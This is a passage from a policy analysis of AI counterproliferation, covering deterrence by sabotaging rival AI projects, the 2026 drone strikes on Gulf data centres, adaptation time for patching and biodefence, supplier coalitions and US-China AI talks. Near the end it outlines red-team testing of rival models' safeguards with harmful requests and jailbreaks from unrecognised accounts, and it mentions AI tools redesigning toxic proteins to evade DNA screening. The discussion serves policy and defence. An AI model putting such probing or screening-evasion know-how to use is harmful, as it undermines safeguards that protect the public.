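According to the paper, the lower steps should be enough. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. The paper also argues that a state probably could not escape by burying its data centres, because building underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

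Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the threat of retaliation comes after it. Under MAIM a state has to attack before its rival succeeds, on the basis of what its spies think a computer is doing. Jason Ross Arnold makes this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Suppose that one large data centre in 20 houses a project dangerous enough to justify sabotage, and that an intelligence agency judges any given site correctly 90 percent of the time:

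share of accused sites that are really dangerous = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent

About two-thirds of the accused sites would be doing something harmless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, so no foreigner would see its secrets. This would help a great deal if it worked, but they call it speculative.

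It is just as uncertain where to draw the line. *Superintelligence Strategy* is most concerned with AI that improves itself with little human involvement, but developers are automating their research gradually, so a rival could not identify the day on which the automation became intolerable. Publishing an escalation ladder shows a rival how an attack might grow, but not what would provoke one. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned the parallel with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

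Sabotage may also achieve less than the name suggests. Developers save copies of a model throughout training so they can resume after a fault. If a missile destroys the site, the owner loses the chips but can continue from the latest copy elsewhere. Secretly corrupting the training does more harm because the saved copies may be corrupt too, but the harm continues only until someone notices. The paper argues in response that a state can strike again, or threaten things its rival values more than a data centre. Either option makes the threat more frightening but also more dangerous to carry out. Israel attacked countries without nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM is meant to operate between countries that have them.

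*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that danger and proposes to reduce it by putting data centres far from cities and relying on cyberattacks before missiles. It argues that the alternatives are worse, because a treaty not backed by force would collapse and an American attempt to build superintelligence alone would provoke China. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The argument is fairly convincing as a prediction that major powers will spy on and sometimes sabotage each other's AI projects, but much less so as a claim that this will keep relations between them stable. It also offers little protection against terrorists, since *Superintelligence Strategy* says that deterrence requires rational actors and that other measures must keep chips from actors who can't be deterred.

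### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The first physical attacks on large commercial data centres came on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, and had little to do with superintelligence. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that banks, a payments company and a ride-hailing service had outages. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that one can fail without taking down the rest, but the attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once.

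*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone in Bahrain then failed in April, taking the whole region offline. In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved, some using backups.

Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards are the only source for this claim. Later accounts of the damage, including Markovic's, date it to March and April.

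These strikes hit cloud computing sites in a war that had already begun. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military, and Amazon declined to comment on this. No report shows that the attacks interrupted the training of a leading model. The strikes are therefore poor evidence that states will deter one another's AI projects, though they show that a middling power can find such sites and disable them for months. AI data centres would be easier to hit because they tend to be far larger than the cloud sites Iran damaged, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

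The losses also support doubts that sabotage destroys much. Customers lost time if they had a copy of their data elsewhere, and lost the data only if they didn't. An AI developer would probably keep copies of a valuable model in more than one region.

Iran made investors more cautious. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the large Emirati campus whose first phase is Stargate UAE. But construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The Emirates now seem likely to spread the campus across several sites and are considering putting parts of it underground or inside mountains. They are also planning drone interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete.

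Iran's repeated threats against the Emirates complicate the case for MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. But the Emirates have reason to fortify theirs against Iran, and a rival power that saw a data centre being built inside a mountain could not easily tell whether the purpose was protection from Iran or preparation for a bid for dominance.

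### Using the time before a capability spreads

Neither sabotage nor seizure can retrieve a published model, so some researchers would put most of the effort into preparing before such models arrive. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide spread, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

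Her argument depends on the difference between watching the most advanced models and stopping a particular ability. A government can watch the most advanced models by following the largest computing centres, which keep growing. But a particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, costs less to develop every year. She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up suspicious of anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on a fixed AI ability would similarly grow more intrusive while working less well.

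Toner agrees that AI misuse could be catastrophic, and she still sees a use for denial if it is limited and temporary. The usable time can be written as

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders can clearly foresee the capability

Restrictions can delay the spread of a capability, and better testing can warn defenders of it sooner. If a developer's trials show in January that the next models will help novices with a known pathogen, and comparable weights appear in October, defenders have nine months to prepare. Waiting for the finished model in June might have left them only four. She wants them to use this time to train the operators of power and water systems, build AI-based defences, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery.

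Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a broader version of this case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread of a given capability. The definition is useful because it separates how far a capability will spread from how much damage it will do once it has spread, which people often mix up.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of denial. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that controls on the spread of AI would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, and would place defences where there is enough context to recognise misuse. For example, a request to a model for a persuasive message doesn't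 show whether the sender is a thief, so they would rely on the email provider, which can check the address, the links and the attachment.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation, which had a physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. A government could go through similar diplomacy and conflict to control AI and achieve much less.

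The argument for resilience is strong for harms that are frequent and recoverable. A bank that loses money to fraud can improve its checks before the next attempt. The argument is weaker for an attack that kills thousands of people the first time, because there are no smaller failures to learn from. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and therefore calls for lasting restrictions on models that could help with either. Toner shares much of the concern but doubts that the restrictions can last. If she is right, someone who fears a catastrophe has more reason to invest in defence, since the restrictions will eventually fail.

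### Patching against the clock

Software is the clearest test of whether the buffer is long enough. Suppose a new hosted model can find a serious flaw in a widely used program, and defenders use it to find the flaw on the first day. An open-weight model with the same ability follows four to seven months later, the lag that the UK's AI Security Institute measured on cyber tasks. That gives defenders 122 to 213 days to fix the flaw before anyone can use the open-weight model to find it.

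The maker first has to write a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days. Then the users have to install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch appeared to fix half of them. About 8 percent were still open after a year. If the rest fall at a steady rate between those two points, the share still open t days after the patch is

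share still open = 50 percent × (8 ÷ 50)^((t − 55) ÷ 310)

The formula applies from day 55 onwards. The table shows how many systems would still have the flaw when the open-weight model arrived.

| Time to write the patch | Open-weight model after 4 months | Open-weight model after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 37 percent | About 21 percent |
| 90 days | Well over half | About 33 percent |

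In the slow case with a four-month lag, users have had the patch for only 32 days, and Verizon found that most organisations do little in the first month. Even in the best case, a fifth of systems remain exposed. Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maker fixed.

The example is harsh in assuming that users will install patches no faster than before, because they can speed up. A 2021 US directive generally gives federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If everyone met that deadline, most of the exposure in the table would disappear. AI can also speed up the writing and testing of patches. But one hosted model may find thousands of flaws at once, as Anthropic's Mythos did before Project Glasswing shared it with defenders, and a small water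 company still has to install each patch without shutting off the water.

### Masks, antidotes and DNA orders

A gas mask protects its wearer against sarin, whether the sarin came from a state or a cult. Armies have relied on such protection since the First World War, when better masks made gas far less deadly to trained troops. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports this kind of defense by promising help to members attacked with chemical weapons.

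The same principle applies to computers. A hospital that keeps backups offline and runs its medical equipment on a separate network from its email can survive an attack through a flaw that nobody knew about. These measures work without a patch, so they are the best use of the buffer for organisations that cannot patch quickly.

Civilians are harder to protect than soldiers because nerve agents act within minutes and they do not carry masks. Israel handed out masks and antidote to its whole population before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's missiles carried ordinary explosives, but several people suffocated in masks they had fitted wrongly, and many others injected themselves with the antidote needlessly. In the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack, the most useful defences were hospitals that recognised nerve agent poisoning and had the drugs to treat it.

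Screening DNA orders remains a safeguard even after someone has downloaded an AI model. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA, and many suppliers compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer. The Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and President Trump ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025. Suppliers that do not screen remain a gap, and machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory could widen it.

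Screening has already had to adapt to AI once. Researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software no longer recognised many of them. They reported the weakness to suppliers and government agencies in confidence, helped to improve the software, and published the work in *Science* only in October 2025, about two years after they had started. The improved software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. This is a good example of what Toner recommends, but it depended on friendly researchers finding the weakness first and on a small industry that could coordinate quietly, which millions of software users cannot do.

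Vaccines take much longer. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and international health bodies now aim for 100 days. Both counts start when scientists identify the pathogen, which may happen only after an attack, so the whole adaptation buffer can pass before work on a specific vaccine starts. Toner therefore favours broad measures such as disease monitoring, protective equipment and drugs that work against many viruses. These would limit an outbreak, but people would die before the response caught up.

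The pace of AI may defeat defenders even where each single problem is manageable. The number of adaptations that they must handle at once is

adaptations under way = new dangerous capabilities per year × years needed for each

If a new capability appears every four months and each takes a year to prepare for, defenders must run three programmes at once. If they have the staff for only two, they fall further behind every year. Toner says she does not like society's chances if several new threats arrive together within a few years. A short delay in releasing dangerous weights would then help more than usual, because it slows the arrival of new work for defenders who are already behind.

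Patches and stockpiles can't protect against some capabilities. If a rival state automates AI research and pulls ahead, its advantage spreads through its economy, intelligence services and armed forces, and no single measure protects against all of that. Another state can try to slow the rival by restricting its access to chips and improving security, deter it, or keep up. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale with old industrial equipment. Some controllers in power stations and factories will stay in service for decades, though their makers no longer write patches for them. Owners can disconnect or replace these controllers, but a seven-month buffer is too short to replace most of them.

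## Getting other suppliers and rivals to apply the controls

A government can deny access to chips, guard model weights and check users only where its laws apply. An actor of concern that it turns away can try a supplier in another country, so the controls stay effective only if other suppliers, including rivals, adopt similar ones.

### What one holdout can undo

How much damage a holdout does depends on what it supplies. A chipmaker outside the controls that produces 5 percent of the world's advanced chips can meet at most 5 percent of the demand. A developer that publishes a model's weights can supply everyone:

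capability anyone can download = capability of the best model that any developer publishes

Nine careful developers cannot keep a capability out of circulation if a tenth publishes a model as good as theirs. Persuading one developer to hold back gains time only until the next one publishes a comparable model. Suppose three developers plan to publish models in March, May and September that could help with the same kind of attack. Defenders gain two months if the first developer holds back, and six if the first two do.

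AI has one advantage over older technologies, which is that an agreement among suppliers would need few signatories. Kyle Chan observes in the Brookings essays that American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the top models. But China would have to be one of the signatories, because Chinese developers publish most of their best models.

### Supplier groups and their vetoes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from its main condition of sale. China has since opposed India's membership and sold reactors to Pakistan, saying an older agreement allows the sales. By making exceptions for their own partners, the United States and China have both weakened the rule.

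The need for consensus also slows the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members found it much harder to agree on new controls. The United States, Britain and several other countries responded by writing similar controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology into their own laws. The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, after talks with the United States.

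A small coalition of suppliers can act much faster than a large group, which suits AI. It works well when its members make something nobody else can, as the Dutch do with the most advanced chipmaking machines. It can do little about open-weight models while the main publishers of those models are outside it.

### Resolution 1540

Supplier groups bind only their members. In April 2004, less than three months after A. Q. Khan's confession, the UN Security Council tried to extend controls to every state by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540, which is binding. It requires states to refuse to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, make such activity a crime, protect the relevant materials and control their export. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority, so governments did not have to agree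 on a list of terrorists first.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 may already cover a small part of AI. It applies to "related materials", which include technology on a country's own control list that someone could use to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a government added the weights of a model with expert virology skills to its list, the resolution would arguably require it to protect them. The resolution doesn't cover most cyberattacks or ordinary armed drones.

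A new UN Security Council resolution could require every state to outlaw the use of AI for mass-casualty attacks, protect the weights of dangerous models and make hosting companies watch for misuse. It would bind countries that would never join an American coalition. China, Russia and the United States each have a veto, so all three would have to accept it, but they did vote for the 2004 resolution.

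Enforcement would be harder. The committee that monitors compliance with Resolution 1540 relies mainly on states' own reports and cannot punish anyone. More than twenty years after the resolution was adopted, many states still have gaps in their laws, and some lack the inspectors to enforce the laws they have. A country with no AI specialists would struggle to judge whether a local hosting company was monitoring its users properly.

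### What an AI bargain would have to offer

Most countries accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it promised them help with nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Such help sometimes backfired. India promised to use a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States peacefully, then used them to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Suppliers later preferred to sell reactor fuel rather than the plants that make it. The AI equivalent is to offer access to hosted models rather than their weights.

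Countries without chips or leading models would want several things in return for restraint. The table compares what nuclear suppliers offer with what AI suppliers could offer.

| Nuclear offer | Possible AI offer | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors and fuel | Affordable hosted models and computing time | The supplier can switch them off |
| A reserve of fuel for countries whose supply fails | Access through several providers, with published rules for cutting it off | Nobody has agreed on such rules |
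| Training, and help with medicine and farming | Models that work well in local languages, hospitals and schools | Open-weight models already offer some of this |
| Help with reactor safety | Early patches and defensive tools for banks and power companies | The organisations Washington cleared for Mythos 5 in June 2026 were American |
| A vote in the IAEA | A say in where the thresholds lie | Companies and a few governments set them |

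The fuel reserve is probably the most useful precedent. The IAEA has a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a member in good standing can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. A country choosing an AI supplier has a similar worry, especially since the June 2026 directive shut down two American models worldwide in a day. It would gain from joining a bargain if

(value of hosted access × chance that access lasts) − cost of the conditions > value of the best free model

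Suppose that hosted access is worth 100 units a year to a country, the best open-weight model is worth 80, and the conditions on hosted access impose a burden of 15. If the country sees a 10 percent chance of losing access, the bargain is worth 90 − 15 = 75, so the open-weight model is the better choice. If a firm guarantee cuts that chance to 1 percent, the bargain is worth 99 − 15 = 84, and hosted access is better. The numbers are invented, but they show why a reliable guarantee could matter as much as a better model. The bargain also becomes less attractive as open-weight models improve.

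In return, recipients would have to accept obligations such as checking their data centres' customers, reporting serious misuse and stopping their developers from publishing models above an agreed threshold. Many do not train leading models, so they would give up little at first.

American policy does not yet amount to such an offer. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, that American-led systems must become "the global default". That requires foreign customers to trust American supply. But President Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he meant it literally, countries that want computing power on their own territory could not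 get it from American companies. China's offer is simpler. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A country that accepts it needs no guarantee of supply, but nobody can withdraw the model if someone there misuses it.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. It began in December 2025 with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By mid-2026 it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at the coalition's second summit, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

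On 15 November ten participants went further on security by signing the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI. The signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor". They count a technology as sensitive if its theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or if its misuse could seriously threaten their security.

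That definition is broad enough to include terrorists and criminals as well as rival states. It's less clear that it includes model weights, because although it mentions software and knowledge, it covers things "essential to SI supply chains", and a finished model is what the supply chain produces. The declaration doesn't mention open-weight models.

It also lacks the mechanisms of a supplier group, such as a control list and a way to share refusals. The San Francisco signatories agreed on principles and resolved to set up working groups. They proposed five, of which the groups on supply chain security hubs and on SI security and resilience seem most likely to deal with denial. The other three cover innovation policy, AI adoption and supply chain cooperation.

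The Netherlands and Taiwan take part in Pax Silica but are not among the signatories of its declaration. Their governments have the most direct authority over the two companies that are hardest to replace, the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC. Both governments already control some exports, and they may still join the working groups.

Trust between the signatories could also be better. The United States released a chip rule at the same time as the security declaration, and the rule affects companies in Singapore and Israel, which had both just signed. Even if the restrictions are justified, an ally that learns of them as it signs may be slower to share what it knows about its own companies.

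Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best placed grouping of its kind. Part of the attraction for a smaller member, according to an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, is that a country that invests in the supply chain can hope to help write the rules. The signatories still have to decide which technologies to protect and on what terms they may move between countries. Pax Silica could therefore become part of an access bargain for countries with money, minerals or ports to contribute, though it has less to offer countries with none of these.

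### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency system for AI incidents in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the idea in Washington a few days later. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange in November. The White House described the channel and the dialogue in similar terms.

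Trump said this did not mean sharing technology. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Bessent said in prepared remarks on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. VOA (2026) reports that anonymous sources told Reuters other planned talks would deal with misuse. It adds that the incident channel was not yet working.

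The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, but the account does not mention weapons in that context.

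Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, without saying what they would be. In Shenzhen he had told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal with China but no global body, though the announcement is too vague to tell whether he does.

| Subject | What officials said | Status after Shenzhen |
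|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September | Agreed, but not working in mid-November |
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments announced it in September | Agreed |
| Comparing ways to test models | Bessent expected it on 10 November | No published agreement |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent reported it on 20 November | Spoken agreement, with no published text |
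| "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them on 20 November | No details |
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | Xi spoke in September of preventing misuse together, and sources said that talks were planned | No published commitment |

The last row matters most for counterproliferation but contains the least. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the September talks, Xi said the two sides can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The statement shows willingness to discuss the subject, but it doesn't commit either government to deny anything to anyone.

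Even the incident channel may not cover non-state actors. An investor interviewed by AFP asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. An AI agreement could similarly name the theft of a leading model's weights, or an attack by AI agents that neither government controls.

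The channel would be useful if, for example, criminals in China used AI to attack an American power company. Beijing could say that it was not responsible and help to stop them, but only if someone answered the call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore rightly stresses the need to talk regularly, because a line that officials use only in emergencies may fail when they need it.

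### China's position

China has long objected to supplier clubs it did not help create. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but is not a member of the Australia Group or Wassenaar. In 2021 it won a UN General Assembly vote for a resolution on peaceful uses of technology, which reflected its complaint that export controls hold back developing countries. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA.

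This position serves China's interests, since American controls are aimed largely at China. But many countries without chips share the complaint, and they would have to apply any worldwide control. The State Department says Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any one country, but China has little reason to believe this while American officials describe AI as a race to be won.

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China objected to exclusive groups but also called on countries to work together against the malicious use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. China therefore objects to who sets the controls and whom they exclude, but accepts, at least in principle, the aim of denying these capabilities to non-state actors.

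China may be starting to restrict its own developers. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, says that the government sent officials from its internet regulator and its main planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Because anyone abroad can download a published model, a limit on release would also limit exports.

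China has the legal means to go further. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation systems, to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of the video app TikTok. Formal export limits on leading models could do more to keep dangerous weights from terrorists than anything in the San Francisco Declaration. But the report describes only discussions, and Beijing might want limits to protect a commercial lead rather than to prevent misuse. Limits designed for commercial reasons could still allow the sale of a dangerous model to a friendly government.

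### Common enemies and rival suppliers

Rivals have cooperated before to keep weapons material from terrorists. In 2018, American, Chinese, Russian and other specialists helped Nigeria replace the fuel in a small Chinese-built research reactor in the north of the country. They sent about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium back to China, partly because officials worried that a group like Boko Haram might seize it. Nigeria kept a working reactor that runs on less dangerous fuel, so the operation was also a small access bargain.

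The same interest exists with AI, because a released pathogen would not stop at a border and criminals can use AI to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Chan's warning about "safety arbitrage" between American and Chinese models adds a practical reason to cooperate. The Brookings collection has both American and Chinese authors, which shows that specialists in the two countries can discuss this together. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also found experts who saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management.

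The Nigerian operation was easy in one important way, because neither Washington nor Beijing lost anything by moving the uranium. But the AI models a terrorist might misuse are also the products the two countries compete to sell, so each can present its rival's product as the danger. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous", said attackers were using them, and concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead. The US government was also considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

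Beijing could reply that many of the best-documented cases of misuse, including the Yemeni missile cell and the intrusions in Ukraine, involved an American model. That evidence is skewed because Anthropic publishes the misuse it finds, while nobody can observe most uses of a downloaded model. A company that reports misuse therefore gives a rival government evidence to use against the company's own country. If Washington and Beijing want more such reports, they will need to agree not to treat each one as proof of negligence.

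The United States and China also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group that China blames for attacks, from one of its terrorism lists, and China protested. A joint list of banned users would quickly run into such disputes. Qi Haotian notes that skills and technology pass between the state and private sectors. This adds another difficulty, because hackers may work for themselves one week and for a government the next.

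An agreement about capabilities would avoid much of this. Both governments could forbid their developers to give unknown users detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, regardless of the user's cause. Cyber abilities would be much harder to include, because each government uses them against the other. The governments' shared interest is strongest for biological weapons and probably too weak to support a general agreement on AI. Chan himself considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

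### What the United Nations covers

UN work on AI and security has mostly concerned how armed forces use AI. Government experts on autonomous weapons meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block a binding agreement that most want. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more consultations on these weapons. It also passed its first resolution on military AI in general that month.

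A treaty requiring human control over weapons would bind governments but would not by itself stop an armed group from putting targeting software on a commercial drone. To prevent that, the treaty would also have to control transfers of the software and parts. UNIDIR's work on converted drones may help governments control these transfers.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has come closer to addressing the problem. The document from the 2024 Seoul summit called for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors. About 60 countries supported it, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the final declaration.

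The UN's newer scientific panel on AI and its annual dialogue on AI governance deal only with non-military uses. Neither this work nor the talks on weapons clearly covers a terrorist's use of a commercial model. The Security Council could cover it with a resolution like Resolution 1540, if its permanent members wanted to.

### What rivals could verify

The United States and China could check some promises much more easily than others. If they agreed not to let their developers publish weights above a certain capability threshold, any violation would be public. Each country could download the other's new models and test them without inspectors or access to data centres. This would not detect secret transfers of weights to a friendly state or group, but it would detect open publication, which is the most widespread danger.

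Each side could also test the model safeguards on the other's hosted models by sending harmful requests and recording the answers. If a model wrongly answers a fixed share of such requests, and each test is independent, the number of requests needed for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure is

requests needed = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − share wrongly answered)

This comes to about 300 requests for a failure rate of 1 percent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent. Skilled attackers look for the few jailbreaks that work, so the testers would have to do the same. They would also need accounts that the provider did not recognise, because it could otherwise give them a version of the model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, so official testers from China would need an exception. Each government would also worry about revealing its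 most dangerous questions to the other.

Limits on training would require much more. Inspectors would have to count chips, account for chip-hours and find undeclared sites, and each country would fear that the inspectors were choosing targets for sabotage. Human control of weapons is even harder to verify, because an inspector may not learn by looking at a drone whether its software needs a person's approval to fire, and the owner can change that software after the inspector leaves. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

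Governments can tell each other about AI incidents without inspectors, but only if they know about the incidents themselves. According to Delo, no American federal law makes AI developers report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the White House accord with leading companies sets no deadline for reporting them. The main US testing centre has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese officials have more power over companies, but several agencies share it, some of which lack technical skill. Many of China's best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. Each government could fix its own weaknesses through its laws and budget, without the other's agreement.
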